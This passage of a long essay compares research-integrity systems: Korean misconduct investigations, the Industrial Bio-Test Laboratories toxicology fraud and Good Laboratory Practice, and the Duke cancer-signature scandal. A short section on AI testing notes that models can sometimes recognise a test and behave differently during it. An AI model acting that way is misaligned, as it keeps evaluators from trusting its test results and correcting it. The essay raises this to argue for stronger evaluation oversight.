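The NRF then asks the university where the professor did the research to investigate. This happens even if a student went to the NRF because she distrusted that university. The guidelines let the university decide whether to ask the NRF to take over if it lacks experts or doubts that it can be fair.

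The university should open a preliminary inquiry within 30 days and finish it within another 30. Unless the professor admits everything, this stage only decides whether the case deserves a full investigation. The university can secure the evidence before it appoints anyone to examine it. It must tell the student the outcome in writing within ten days of the end of the inquiry and, if it is dropping the case, explain why. It does not owe this explanation to an anonymous informant.

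A full investigation needs a panel of at least five people. At least 30% must come from outside the university and at least half must be experts in the field, including one outsider. The professor's relatives, former students and research partners cannot serve. The panel can summon the professor, who must attend, and demand his raw data. With the university head's approval, it can also keep the people involved out of the laboratory.

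The panel has to prove misconduct, but the burden of proof moves to the professor if he deliberately destroys the material it requested or refuses to hand it over. This may be the most useful rule in the guidelines for cases of fabricated data, because he cannot defeat the case by withholding his notebooks. The burden does not move if he merely kept poor records.

The university has six months from the start of the preliminary inquiry to reach a decision, though it can extend this if it gives reasons. The student and the professor then have 30 days to object. The objection goes to the head of the same university, who should normally resolve it within 60 days. If the education ministry funded the research through its programmes, the student or the professor can afterwards ask the ministry or the agency it designates for a new investigation.

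The NRF also reviews the university's report with a checklist and consults experts if something looks wrong. It warns universities in its guide that following every item does not guarantee a reasonable conclusion.

If the panel finds misconduct, the university disciplines the professor, and the government may stop or recover his grant and bar him from new ones. He can appeal the government's penalty to the Researcher Rights Protection Committee, which the science ministry set up.

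The university must keep the student's name confidential and protect her from retaliation. It is responsible if she suffers for reporting or if her identity is revealed against her will. She loses this protection if she knew the allegation was false. On paper, she is far better protected than Young June Ryu, the doctor who lost his job after reporting Hwang to a television producer. In a small laboratory, however, the professor may guess who reported him from who had access to the photographs, and confidentiality rules can do little to prevent that.

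If she also has evidence that the professor cheated the government out of money, she can report it to the Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission. In September and October 2025, the commission ran a special reporting period for research funding fraud, such as passing off a finished development as a new one. The technology university UNIST's notice *Special Reporting Period for Fraudulent Receipt of R&D Funds* (2025) advertised confidentiality and rewards of up to 3 billion won (about $2 million).

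### What the case numbers show

The NRF has overseen 83 misconduct cases since 2021. Investigators missed the six-month deadline in 49 of them, and 22 stayed open for more than a year, according to Retraction Watch's *Misconduct cases remain unresolved for years in South Korea, data show* (2026). Some had not got past the preliminary stage. The longest completed inquiry took 911 days, and another had been running for 1,037 days on 1 October 2026, as ZDNet Korea reported in *Lawmaker Kim Sun-min: Why a Three-Year Preliminary Inquiry?* (2026).

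Some delay is understandable, because an investigator may need to find old samples or wait for an expert. The missing records are harder to excuse. Retraction Watch reports that in more than half of the 83 cases, the NRF could not confirm when the preliminary inquiry had begun or ended, which makes deadlines hard to enforce.

An earlier survey counted findings of misconduct and happened to produce the same total. In 2021 the Korean Council for University Education asked roughly 400 universities for their misconduct decisions, and 53 of them reported 83 cases, according to Asia Economy's *Thesis Forgery, Plagiarism, Theft... Widespread Research Misconduct in Universities Nationwide*. Some 350 universities had no reported case. Many of these are small or do little laboratory research, but others may not have looked for misconduct, and the survey doesn't show which.

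One of the 83 cases did involve false data. A university dismissed a professor in a medical field after confirming that two of his papers contained falsified images that did not match the experimental results. The results were the whistleblower's own, which made the mismatch easier for them to notice.

Outsiders and insiders also uncovered a case at Yonsei University in Seoul. Readers had flagged dozens of a cardiologist's papers on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research, and journals retracted two of them in January 2023 after a whistleblower pointed out problems. That August, Yonsei's integrity committee found him guilty of duplicate publication, according to Retraction Watch's *Exclusive probe suggests new retraction awaiting embattled Korean heart doctor* (2023).

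The clearest example of officials finding misconduct by searching for it is their review of 458 papers that listed the under-age children of national university professors as co-authors. They identified 34 cases of misconduct. Seoul National University accounted for 21 of these cases, from only 65 papers, as Lee reports in *Most Cases of Fraudulent Papers Involving National University Professors' Children and Co-authors*. A systematic check of a suspicious category can therefore find a good deal of misconduct that nobody had proved before, although checking whether a teenager contributed to a paper is much easier than checking whether a cell line exists. The penalties were light. Asia Economy reported that the university had issued 18 warnings and one caution, and that the other two people had already moved elsewhere.

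Penalty statistics mostly reflect misused money. Over five years the government sanctioned 350 cases in national research projects, imposed 334 bans and took steps to recover 11.8 billion won, about $8 million. At least 141 of the cases involved spending funds on something other than their stated purpose, according to Asia Economy's *350 Cases of Fraud Detected in National R&D Projects Over 5 Years*. Auditors can routinely check financial records, but the research guidelines do not create a comparable routine for experimental data.

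None of these figures measures how much fabrication the committees miss. The government and a state institute commissioned surveys of research ethics activities in 2008 and of researchers' views in 2009, but a survey of views cannot measure it either. Myung-Hee Chung, who had chaired the Seoul inquiry into Hwang, said at the 2016 forum that the same kind of misconduct had continued for ten years, but did not give a count. Chung blamed pressure to publish and a funding system that gave large sums to a few groups.

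There is even less evidence on how well Korean IRBs work. Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of whether they detect false data, and there is little reason to expect that IRBs would, since they approve studies before the data exist.

*Between Fraud and Hope* (Myungsim Kim, Jongyoung Kim and Bak, 2018) found that the scandal interrupted Korean stem cell publications only briefly. The government required universities to create or strengthen IRBs and integrity committees, and kept funding the field in the hope of economic returns. This suggests that stricter oversight did not cripple the research, but also that some of the pressure that had helped Hwang remained. *Reflections on the Research Misconduct Cases in East Asia*, an editorial in the same journal, left open whether scientists' behaviour had changed.

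### Universities that judge their own staff

A university that finds a prominent researcher guilty of misconduct may lose grants and reputation. Seoul National University had hosted Hwang's stem cell bank months before it investigated him. The guidelines reduce this conflict of interest by requiring outsiders on the panel, but a panel of five needs only two. The head of the university also appoints the panel, confirms its verdict and receives objections to it.

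Defenders of the arrangement can point to the Hwang case, in which Seoul National University exposed its most famous scientist less than four weeks after deciding to investigate. It could do this because it controlled the laboratory and employed everyone in it. An outside body would have had to negotiate for access. But the university acted only after journalists, young scientists and a co-author had made the accusations public, and few cases attract so much attention.

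A recent decision at Korea University shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge the result. A complainant used a government petition website to accuse the daughter of a former presidential candidate of splitting similar research across several papers. The university opened its investigation in December 2025 and appointed a panel with at least half its members from outside, well above the minimum. On 4 August 2026 its integrity committee confirmed that there was no misconduct, according to iNews24's *Korea University: "Not Research Misconduct"* (2026). The committee considered her theses and seven journal articles, and apparently regarded reusing theory and data as normal practice.

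An acquittal does not show that the university was biased, but the case took more than six months, and readers would need the panel's full reasoning to assess it. Under the guidelines, a university may publish its investigation report after a decision but does not have to. Making publication the default, with names removed where necessary, would answer this criticism better than adding another outsider to the panel.

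### The appeals committee

The science ministry created the Researcher Rights Protection Committee partly because penalties varied widely between ministries. The science and industry ministries usually banned researchers for three or four years for abandoning a project, but the ministry for small businesses imposed only one or two years in 66% of such cases. The committee was to review objections to about 1,000 disciplinary actions a year, according to Asia Economy's *Researcher Rights Protection Committee Lost Its Way While Pursuing Fairness*.

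In June 2021 the committee considered 26 appeals and reduced the penalty in 19. One professor had to repay 50 million won of student wages instead of 200 million. The committee cut another professor's ban, accumulated through similar misconduct on four projects, from 20 years to five. It also shortened a ban for duplicate publication, which it considered a simple mistake without personal gain. Bong-su Kim reported in *Is the Moon Jae-in Government's Laboratory Reform Regressing?* that critics accused the committee's members of protecting their own.

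A ministry official replied that the committee was taking account of court rulings on earlier penalties and making the system more realistic. That defence is reasonable, because a ban that a court will annul does not deter anyone. The government had to revoke Hwang's science award twice for a similar reason. But the committee also recommended turning its lenient standards into general rules, including a five-year time limit on penalties, which could protect people whose fabrication comes to light late.

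The 26 appeals are poor evidence about fabricated data, because half concerned student wages and only six involved research misconduct, including improper authorship. The higher maximum penalties from 2027 will not guarantee harsher punishment, because the appeals committee can still reduce whatever a ministry imposes.

### The attempt to bypass consent during the pandemic

On 2 March 2021, Jae-il Byun and ten other members of parliament introduced two bills to speed up research on infectious diseases. One would have let the national disease control agency permit research on pathogens from patients without their written consent. The other would have reclassified samples such as blood and saliva as "pathogenic resources", which would have removed research on them from ethics review.

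The health ministry argued that frontline staff could not realistically collect written consent in an emergency, and pointed to exceptions in American, European and Japanese law. Opponents replied that the bills copied the exceptions without the safeguards. American rules, for instance, let researchers proceed without consent only after an independent review finds that the risk is minimal and the waiver is necessary.

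Four academic societies, including the Korean Association of Institutional Review Boards, condemned the bills on 19 March. A coalition of 29 organisations, including trade unions, disability groups and nine HIV/AIDS and human rights groups, did the same on 30 March. Members of those nine groups had particular reason to fear that their samples would be used without permission. Neither bill reached a committee vote, and both lapsed when the parliamentary session ended.

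Park and colleagues call this a victory for civil society. The opposition was unusual, since most bills on bioethics attract only a handful of public comments. But they do not cite lawmakers who explained why the bills stalled, so it is a plausible inference that the campaign stopped them. They report that the proposal to drop written consent drew 2,654 objections on the parliament's website, while the proposal to drop ethics review drew seven comments. Koreans were ready to defend a right they could imagine losing, but the ethics committee that protects it had far less public support. It may have survived because of the specialists and the unpopularity of the other bill.

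### False data and harm to participants

The Bioethics and Safety Act and the IRBs address harm to participants. They require health checks for egg donors and limit donations, and a board should ask whether each donor is free to refuse. If this system had worked properly in 2003, it might have protected the two junior researchers in Hwang's laboratory. It would not have prevented the false DNA results, although a board that counted eggs carefully might have noticed that the published totals were far too low.

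The integrity committees, the notebook rules and the penalties in the Innovation Act address fabricated data. Notebooks preserve the evidence, a committee can demand it, and the government can then punish the person responsible. The protections for informants matter for fabrication and for the coercion of donors, since the same insider may know about both.

Under these rules, Ryu could have taken his doubts to an office at Seoul National University, and the university could have secured the cells and notebooks at once if it feared someone might destroy them. He would still have had to come forward, because the guidelines do not require anyone to compare a published result with its raw data until somebody makes an allegation or the university becomes suspicious on its own.

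## Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories: fabricated safety tests and the inspection of raw data

In the United States, government inspectors compare some safety reports with the raw data even when nobody has alleged misconduct. They started after scandals in the 1970s. The best known was at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), a company near Chicago that tested drugs, pesticides and other chemicals on animals. Manufacturers paid for the tests and gave the reports to regulators as evidence that their products were safe. *"Ashamed" to Put His Name to It* (Rosner and Markowitz, 2023) puts IBT's output at about 22,000 toxicology studies, between 35% and 40% of all tests in private American laboratories.

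### How the FDA found the fraud

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, used to judge a study mainly by its written report. Sherwin Gardner, the acting commissioner, told senators in March 1977 that the agency had assumed the evidence it received reflected "high quality professional science". Problems at the drug company Searle had already shaken the FDA's trust, and in 1976 Congress approved 606 posts and $16.4 million for the first year of a programme to inspect research. The hearing record, the U.S. Senate's *Preclinical and Clinical Testing by the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1977* (1977), also contains the inspectors' papers.

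In April 1976 FDA inspectors examined IBT's long-term rat study of the drug Isoprinosine. IBT's staff had noted many tumours when they cut open the dead animals, but had sent only a small share to the consulting pathologist. The client, and then the FDA, received only the pathologist's count. IBT and the chemical company Monsanto refused to show the inspectors the records of another study, which tested TCC, an antibacterial ingredient in most deodorant soaps.

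Inspectors returned in June to examine a 22-month rat study of naproxen, an arthritis drug that the FDA had approved three months earlier. It was the only long-term rodent study of the drug. The FDA later told Syntex, the manufacturer, that the agency's scientists had seen serious deficiencies within half a day, although they needed several weeks to analyse the records in depth.

### What the animal records showed

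The study used 160 rats, divided into a control group and three groups given different doses of the drug. Adrian Gross, a veterinary pathologist, and Manfred Hein, a pharmacologist, found that IBT had recorded weights for rats that were already dead. According to one record, rat 15 died on 26 October 1970, but staff recorded its weight on 4 February 1971 and 12 more times after that. Rat 34 was recorded at 390 grams, then 598, then 403, within 15 days. Gross and Hein thought it likely that staff had not marked the animals clearly and had mixed them up between cages, so some of this was probably incompetence.

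In March 1971, IBT staff recorded that rat 20, a control male, had died and was too decomposed to examine. Almost five months later they recorded its death again, this time with a pituitary tumour the size of a large pea and two other tumours. Nobody told the consulting pathologist about the pituitary tumour. He concluded from the tissue he received that the animal was female, and the samples on file included ovaries. IBT still reported the rat as male and left out the pituitary tumour.

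Of the 96 log entries for rats that died during the study, 55 were marked "TBD", for "too badly decomposed". In 48 of those cases the technician had also destroyed the animal. IBT reported findings such as pneumonia or lung congestion for at least 20 of these rats without mentioning the decomposition. It had no laboratory records of the blood tests it reported and could produce records of only 32 of roughly 100 weighings.

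Gross and Hein pointed out that no reader of the report could have spotted the problems with the weights. IBT had given only the average weight for each group, without the weights of individual animals or any measure of how much they varied.

The omissions did not always favour the drug. IBT's notes listed pituitary tumours in five of the 16 control rats alive at the end of the study and in one of the 27 or 28 surviving rats that had received naproxen. IBT reported none of these tumours, though reporting them would have made naproxen look better.

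The FDA argued that the application for naproxen contained an untrue statement of a material fact. It did not allege that the drug was dangerous. Under the drug law, an untrue statement was enough to withdraw approval even if nobody had known it was untrue, which is a lower standard than the one for research misconduct. But Syntex was entitled to a hearing first, and the drug was still on sale in March 1977 while the company repeated the rat study. Richard Crout, who directed the FDA's drug bureau, explained to the senators that uncertainty about safety is enough to keep a new drug off the market, but once a drug is on sale the government has to make the case against it. IBT's study was worthless as evidence of safety, but that did not mean the drug was harmful, and naproxen is still a common painkiller.

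### What the customers knew

Robert Hill, who was responsible for the study at Syntex, visited IBT in 1969, and a colleague visited in 1970, but neither examined any raw data. When the first report arrived in November 1971, Hill found so many errors and omissions that he warned Joseph Calandra, IBT's president, that regulators would reject it. He returned his marked-up copy and kept no duplicate. IBT sent a revised report in March 1972, and Hill believed that it had done no new laboratory work for it. He told the inspectors that he had mentioned his doubts to an FDA official, who advised him to submit the report and let the agency judge it. Neither man seems to have made a note of the conversation. The FDA received the revised version of the report.

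Monsanto, IBT's largest customer, was more deeply involved. Paul Wright left Monsanto in 1970 to direct IBT's rat studies and returned in 1972 as toxicology manager. Philip Smith, an assistant toxicologist at IBT, later testified about its tests of PCBs, industrial chemicals that had spread through the environment. He said IBT had no body weights for parts of the study and that he had watched Wright "make up numbers" to fill the gaps. In 1975 a Monsanto manager asked Calandra to change "slightly tumorigenic" to "does not appear to be carcinogenic" in a PCB report, and Calandra made the change.

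Rosner and Markowitz, who describe these events, have been expert witnesses in lawsuits against Monsanto. Smith testified in 1987, years after the events. The change of wording is better documented, because the letters survive. Before the trial, Monsanto maintained that Wright was innocent.

Nobody at IBT appears to have alerted the authorities before the inspections. Otis Fancher, an IBT toxicologist, wrote to colleagues in 1972 that he was "ashamed to publish the work done" and that much of the data was fudged or careless. The inspectors found the evidence themselves because they asked for the records, whereas in the Hwang affair an insider went to a television producer.

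### The audits and the trial

The FDA then had to find out which other products depended on IBT's work. It asked for a list of studies in November 1976, but IBT would name only those its clients had already submitted to the government, and the FDA had no power to make it name the rest. At the March 1977 hearing, Senator Edward Kennedy offered to issue a subpoena. Within days, IBT agreed to list its clients and all its studies since 1967.

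Estimates of how many studies were invalid vary. The most commonly repeated figure is 618 of 867 studies, or 71%, which OnePointe Solutions, a laboratory supplier, attributes to an FDA audit. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pesticides, reportedly gave higher figures. Common Dreams' *"Poison Papers" Snapshot* (2017), an opinion piece hostile to the agency, reports that the EPA accepted at one meeting that over 80% of IBT's results were invalid, and put the share above 90% by 1983.

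These percentages do not measure fraud. The EPA explains in its account of the review that it counted some studies as invalid because the manufacturer had chosen not to audit them. From 1982 it also stopped reviewing a study if the manufacturer named a replacement and agreed to treat the original as invalid. An invalid study might therefore have been fabricated or badly recorded, or the manufacturer might have decided it was not worth defending. Manufacturers had to replace the invalid studies, but the EPA did not automatically take their products off the market.

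A federal grand jury indicted Calandra, Wright and two other IBT managers, Moreno Keplinger and James Plank, in May 1981. Prosecutors accused them of reporting that the TCC study had lasted 24 months when many of the rats had been in it for much less time, and of understating the number that died. The trial began in Chicago in April 1983. The judge declared a mistrial for Calandra, who was ill. According to an EPA press release (1983), the jury found the other three guilty on 21 October. An appeals court upheld the convictions two years later.

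### Good Laboratory Practice, followed through one number

The FDA published its Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) rules in December 1978, and they took effect the following June, according to RQA's *USA Population Safety at Risk*. The EPA adopted similar standards for pesticides and toxic chemicals in November 1983. When the FDA proposed its rules, some laboratories doubted that the agency could legally make them keep records or set up quality assurance units, and others warned that the cost would be prohibitive for small firms, according to FDA replies reproduced by the watchdog group POGO.

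An example from the naproxen study shows how the rules work together. The original records gave the control males' average weight at eight weeks as 401 grams, but IBT reported 321. The two figures differed by 65 grams a week later and by 20 grams at twelve weeks. Plank, who had approved the report, could tell the inspectors only that a technician had probably prepared the table.

GLP requires a written protocol before a study begins. The protocol specifies how often staff weigh the animals, which other tests they do and what statistical methods they plan to use. The sponsor approves it and the study director signs it. Later changes need a reason, a date and the director's signature. An inspector can then check for missed weighings. IBT's naproxen protocol called for weekly weighings, but nobody independent of the study had a duty to check that staff followed it.

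When a technician weighs a rat, she identifies it and writes its weight in ink that day, with the date and her initials. If she corrects a mistake, she must leave the first figure readable and sign, date and explain the change. To lower the recorded average from 401 to 321 grams, someone would have had to alter the weights of many rats and leave a signed explanation each time. Changing only the average would be easier, but the average would no longer match the individual weights.

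The quality assurance unit is meant to catch that mismatch. Its staff must be entirely separate from the people who run the study. They inspect the work while it is under way, report problems to the study director and management, and check that the final report accurately reflects the raw data. Recalculating the average from the weight sheets would give 401 grams. The unit also signs a statement in the report listing the dates of its inspections.

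The unit also keeps a master schedule of the laboratory's studies, which matters because a sponsor may be tempted to repeat a test until it gets the result it wants. After a disappointing result in one PCB study, Monsanto sent IBT cleaner samples and had some of the work repeated. A master schedule would let an inspector see that an earlier study existed, unless the sponsor had used another laboratory.

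One named study director is responsible for the whole study, including the interpretation and the report, so the director could not blame an unknown technician for the 321. When the study ends, the laboratory archives the protocol, raw data, specimens and report, so another pathologist could check the sex of rat 20 from its preserved tissue. But the duty to keep records can expire two years after the FDA approves the product, which may be too soon if a fraud is discovered late.

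FDA inspectors may enter the laboratory, copy its records and do the same calculation as the quality assurance unit. They do not normally see the unit's own list of problems, an exception intended to let its staff write frankly. If a laboratory refuses an inspection, the FDA will not consider its study. The most severe sanction is disqualification, which allows the FDA to disregard the laboratory's studies. The FDA can disqualify a laboratory only if it has broken the rules, the violations have damaged the validity of its studies, and milder measures would not be enough.

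These rules work best against changes made after the measurement. If a technician invents a weight on the day, writes it in ink and initials it, the raw data will match the report. Hwang's duplicate DNA samples would have passed the same comparison. A quality assurance inspector might catch the technician by watching the weighing, or a colleague might report her.

### What inspections have found since

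By March 1977 the FDA had completed 29 of 41 pilot inspections under the draft rules and had reports on 12 of them. Nine laboratories needed no regulatory action and three had problems to correct, according to Gardner's testimony to the U.S. Senate. These results were reassuring, but 12 reports were too few to show how common fabrication was. The FDA planned to inspect every toxicology laboratory that sent it important data at least once every two years.

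A laboratory can pass an inspection while it is falsifying data. Able Laboratories, an American drug maker, had passed several before four FDA inspectors arrived in May 2005 and spent 29 inspection days there. They found large-scale falsification centred on the computer system that processed its chemical tests (Chromatography Online, 2025). Able was testing its own products under manufacturing rules, not GLP, but the case matters for any laboratory with electronic records. Auditors now check the audit trail, the system's automatic log of changes, because a clean printout can omit earlier versions of a result.

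A more recent case involved animal and laboratory tests of medical devices. In February 2024 the FDA warned device makers about unreliable data from outside laboratories, including many in China and India. Some of the results were fabricated or copied from other companies' submissions. In September the FDA sent warning letters to two Chinese laboratories, Mid-Link Technology Testing and the Sanitation & Environmental Technology Institute of Soochow University. In May 2025 it announced that it had found falsified or otherwise invalid data from both and would reject all their studies until they had dealt with the problems.

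The laboratories' internal checks failed, and manufacturers submitted the results anyway. The FDA had an advantage over any single manufacturer because it receives studies from many companies and can notice when the same numbers appear twice. But it acted only after it received the data, and nobody knows how many similar studies it accepted.

### Faithful records of a weak study

A laboratory can follow every GLP rule and still run a study that could not detect the danger. IBT's urine tests had this kind of flaw. Staff tested the rats about four times a year but did not necessarily use the same animals each time, so even with perfect records they could not have followed gradual damage in any one rat. Academic scientists made a similar complaint in 2009 about bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. They objected that regulators gave too much weight to industry-funded GLP studies, which they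 believed had used insensitive animals or methods, and too little to academic studies that had found harm.

Defenders of GLP reply that the rules were never meant to determine whether a study was well designed. When the EPA reviewed IBT's work, it first checked whether the raw data supported the report, and only then whether a study that passed met its testing guidelines. Good records also make design flaws easier to find. Gross could criticise the urine tests because he had the protocol and some of the laboratory notes. This is a good defence if a regulator does carry out the second review, but it fails when a company presents GLP compliance as proof of safety.

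### How AI testing compares

AI developers are in much the same position as IBT's customers, because they pay for the safety tests and supply the evidence. Readers of a system card cannot recalculate the averages without the raw data, just as the FDA's reviewers could not in 1972. This is why access to transcripts is an issue in METR's review of Anthropic's risk reports.

AI developers could adopt most of the GLP rules without waiting for a law. A company could set its test protocol before testing begins, name a person responsible for each evaluation, keep a list of every run and have a separate unit check the system card against the logs. GLP already applies to laboratories that manufacturers run themselves, so AI developers could follow it even though they test their own models.

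The main difference is the regulator's power. The FDA could refuse to approve a drug without an acceptable study, and IBT's clients had to replace their invalid tests. American law does not generally require AI developers to get a regulator's approval of their safety tests before releasing a model. Without that requirement or a regulator's right to inspect, a quality assurance unit would report only to its employer.

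Some checks should be easier for AI evaluations than they were for rat studies. Repeating the naproxen study took years, but a developer that has kept the exact model, prompts and settings can often rerun an evaluation in days. Outsiders with the same files could also rerun it, or recalculate the scores, as outside statisticians did with cancer data from Duke University. Computers also record transcripts automatically. But someone with the right access can delete or filter thousands of them at once, so the developer would need an audit trail that the evaluation team cannot edit.

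The objection about weak studies is stronger for AI. Toxicologists have long-established guidelines for how many animals to use and how long to treat them, but AI evaluators agree far less on how hard to try to elicit a dangerous ability before concluding that a model lacks it. Models can also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it. An inspector could confirm that every transcript was genuine and every score correct, and still not know how the model would behave outside the test.

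## Duke University: reanalysed cancer data and a rewarded whistleblower

Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, statisticians at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, showed that a celebrated cancer study at Duke University in North Carolina was wrong. They worked mostly from public data and, unlike FDA inspectors, had no power to enter a laboratory and copy its records. It took them years to get anyone to act, and by then doctors had used the results to choose drugs for more than a hundred patients. In a separate case at Duke, an employee reported falsified lung data under a law that rewards whistleblowers. Duke paid $112.5 million, and he received almost a third of it.

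### A test to choose cancer drugs

Doctors often can't tell in advance which chemotherapy drug will help a patient. In 2006 Anil Potti, a cancer researcher at Duke, his senior colleague Joseph Nevins and others published a method in *Nature Medicine* for predicting this. They used the NCI60, a panel of human tumour cell lines grown in the laboratory, for which the US government publishes data on how well each chemotherapy drug works. For each drug, they picked the cell lines most sensitive and most resistant to it, then looked for the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups, using microarrays, chips that measure thousands of genes at once. The resulting "signature" was supposed to show whether a patient's tumour resembled the sensitive cells or the resistant ones.

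The paper covered seven common drugs, and more than 200 other papers had cited it by August 2009. Duke opened two lung cancer trials in 2007 and a breast cancer trial in 2008, all of which used the signatures to help decide what treatment patients received. Most accounts put the number of patients at 117, although the enrolment figures in the Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012) add up to 127. The Institute, which advised the US government on health, found that the Duke group had checked its signature for the drug cisplatin only on ovarian cancer, and never on lung tumours, before using it in treating people with lung cancer.

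### How outsiders reconstructed the analysis

Colleagues at MD Anderson wanted to use the method, so Baggerly and Coombes tried to reproduce it. They sent Duke their first questions in November 2006 and a list of errors two weeks later. Potti and Nevins corrected some of the data they had posted online but insisted that the method worked.

Duke didn't describe its methods in enough detail to follow, so Baggerly and Coombes worked backwards, trying different procedures on the public data until one reproduced the published figures exactly. They call this "forensic bioinformatics" in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (2009).

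For the drug doxorubicin, Duke had posted a file of 22 cell lines and 122 patient samples without naming the samples or the genes. The statisticians identified the cell lines by rescaling the public cell line data in the same way and comparing it with the file row by row until they had matched all 8,958 genes. The file labelled the cell line NCI/ADR-RES as sensitive to doxorubicin, although its name is short for "adriamycin resistant" and Adriamycin is a brand name for doxorubicin.

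The patient samples had similar problems. The scientists who collected them had classified 94 patients as sensitive to a closely related drug and 28 as resistant, but Duke reported 23 as sensitive and 99 as resistant. Only 84 of the 122 samples were distinct, and some were labelled both sensitive and resistant. In 2008, Duke replaced the file with a list of 95 samples, of which 80 were distinct and six still had both labels.

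An invented example with four genes shows the two most important kinds of error:

| Row | Gene | Activity in cells the drug kills | Activity in cells that survive | Separates the groups? | On the shifted list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 5 | 5 | No | Yes |
| 2 | B | 9 | 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | C | 4 | 4 | No | Yes |
| 4 | D | 1 | 8 | Yes | No |

Genes B and D are the useful ones. If someone copies each name from one row too high, the published list will contain A and C, and another laboratory that measures those genes in a tumour will learn nothing. This happened with Duke's list for cisplatin. Baggerly and Coombes plotted the listed genes and saw no difference between sensitive and resistant cells. After they moved down one row, a clear pattern appeared, and 41 of the 45 entries matched.

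Duke's authors called such mistakes clerical. A shifted list does not necessarily make the predictions wrong, because the computer may still have used the right numbers. But a shift could not explain the other four entries, which were for DNA repair genes that the authors had cited as a biological reason to believe the result. Two of the four were not on the type of chip that had produced the data.

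Reversed labels are more dangerous. Suppose someone swaps the headings "cells the drug kills" and "cells that survive" in the table. A patient whose tumour has high B and low D should get the drug, but the test will predict that it won't work, and it will predict success for patients the drug cannot help. Baggerly and Coombes found at least one such reversal for every drug they could check in more than one source, including pemetrexed, which a Duke trial was using.

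When the statisticians applied the method without the errors, its predictions were no better than chance. Coombes (2012), in *The need for publicly verifiable and reproducible data and analyses*, put the effort at more than 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work for one person.

Journals were slow to help. *Nature Medicine* published a critical letter in November 2007 alongside a rebuttal from Potti and Nevins, then rejected a second letter in 2008. Two other journals turned the statisticians down. In June 2009 the statisticians learned that Duke was already using the signatures on patients. According to Baggerly (2026) in *Rigor and Reproducibility*, they sent a full paper to a statistics journal, which accepted it within two weeks.

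### Brad Perez's warning

Bradford Perez, a medical student in Potti's laboratory, had seen many of the problems first-hand. He joined in August 2007 for a research year funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large medical charity. He became worried when Potti did not want to fully describe their methods in a paper they were submitting.

Scientists often test a predictive model by cross-validation, in which they build the model on some samples and see whether it predicts the ones they held back. *The Med Student's Memo* (Perez, 2015), written in the spring of 2008, describes how the laboratory undermined this test. For one signature, Perez's colleagues started with 59 cell lines and removed more than half because they did not fit the model, so the remaining samples fitted well. Perez also found that different versions of the laboratory's software gave drastically different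 results. He asked the laboratory to stop all further analysis until independent scientists had repeated the checks, using data obtained from the original sources rather than from the researchers.

This was good advice, and if Duke had followed it the trials would probably have ended within months. But a dean, Philip Goodman, suggested that Perez take his concerns to Nevins, whom Goodman described as a personal friend. The Cancer Letter's *Duke Officials Silenced Med Student Who Reported Trouble in Anil Potti's Lab* (2015) is based on internal emails. In one, Perez reported that Nevins had placed the problem somewhere between research fraud and mere sloppiness or a difference of opinion. Nevins acknowledged a serious conflict of interest but wanted to handle the matter himself. He asked Perez not to send his account to HHMI, because that would in effect start an internal investigation.

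Perez agreed. On 16 April 2008 Nevins and Potti promised to recheck every dataset they had posted, and six days later a dean assured HHMI that nobody had alleged misconduct. Duke has a partial defence, because Perez had written in an email that he did not think a formal investigation was necessary yet. But he was in a weak position, because he needed the deans' help to find another laboratory and was relying on Nevins to make the corrections.

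Perez took his name off at least four manuscripts and spent an extra year in medical school. Duke says it supported him throughout. In 2011 its leaders told the Institute of Medicine that nobody had raised the problems through the university's whistleblower channels, and the Institute wondered in its report why no one had come forward. The Cancer Letter published the memo in January 2015 and said Duke's claims that there had been no whistleblower were false.

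### What the outside reviewers did not see

In September 2009, reviewers at the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the main federal funder of cancer research, found serious discrepancies while reviewing a proposal for another trial of the Duke signatures. The statisticians' paper came out the same month, and the NCI contacted Duke, which stopped enrolling patients in October.

Duke's IRB asked two outside statisticians to review the work and kept their names confidential. The statisticians had to decide whether the Duke researchers had adequately answered the criticisms and whether the methods were still valid. Neither question required them to compare the data with its original source.

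In early November, while the review was under way, the Duke team posted new data on 59 ovarian tumours that it had used to confirm the cisplatin signature. Baggerly found that 43 had the wrong sample labels and the other 16 had the wrong gene labels, so none of the data was usable. He sent a report to Duke on 9 November. According to the Institute of Medicine, Duke's leaders showed the report to Nevins, who asked them to withhold it from the reviewers. They agreed because they worried it might bias the review.

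The reviewers concluded that the approach was "viable and likely to succeed", and Duke restarted the trials in early 2010. But they wrote that they could not find a description of the statistical methods detailed enough to replicate the results. They had accepted Nevins and Potti's assurance that no trial was using the pemetrexed signature, although one had been using it since 2007. The researchers under review had also supplied the data, so the reviewers had in effect found that the method could work if those data were right.

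Duke refused to release the review to Baggerly and Coombes. It became public that spring only because Duke had sent a copy to the NCI, which is subject to the Freedom of Information Act. Sally Kornbluth, a Duke vice dean, later conceded that the outcome would have been different if the university had told the reviewers to consult Baggerly or the NCI's statistician, Lisa McShane.

The university also stood to gain from the tests. By January 2010 it had a licence agreement with CancerGuideDx, a company set up to market them. Some of the investigators had a financial interest in the company. There is no evidence that these financial interests affected the decision to restart the trials, and Kornbluth said she had not known about the conflicts. Her not knowing is a weak defence of the system, because the people managing the review needed to know about them.

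### The false line in the CV

In April 2010 the NCI realised that it was partly funding one of the trials through a grant to Potti, and felt that this justified demanding his data and computer code. McShane could not reproduce the cisplatin results. At a meeting on 29 June, the NCI told Duke to find the original data.

On 16 July The Cancer Letter, a cancer research newsletter, reported that Potti had falsely claimed to have been a Rhodes scholar. Duke put him on leave. Three days later, 31 statisticians and other data experts wrote to the NCI's director about the trials, and by 23 July Duke had suspended them again. *Duke scientist's cancer research is questioned* (Marchione, 2010), an Associated Press story, reported that some of Potti's co-authors had also contacted *Lancet Oncology* with concerns about a 2007 paper.

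William Barry, a Duke statistician, then compared the group's data with the original records. The drug sensitivity figures that Duke had given the NCI for ovarian cancer cells differed from the real ones, and the signature worked only with the false figures. In another dataset, of 133 breast cancer patients, someone had reversed the outcomes of 24. Twelve patients who had responded to treatment were listed as non-responders and twelve non-responders as responders, so an auditor who compared only the totals would have found nothing wrong.

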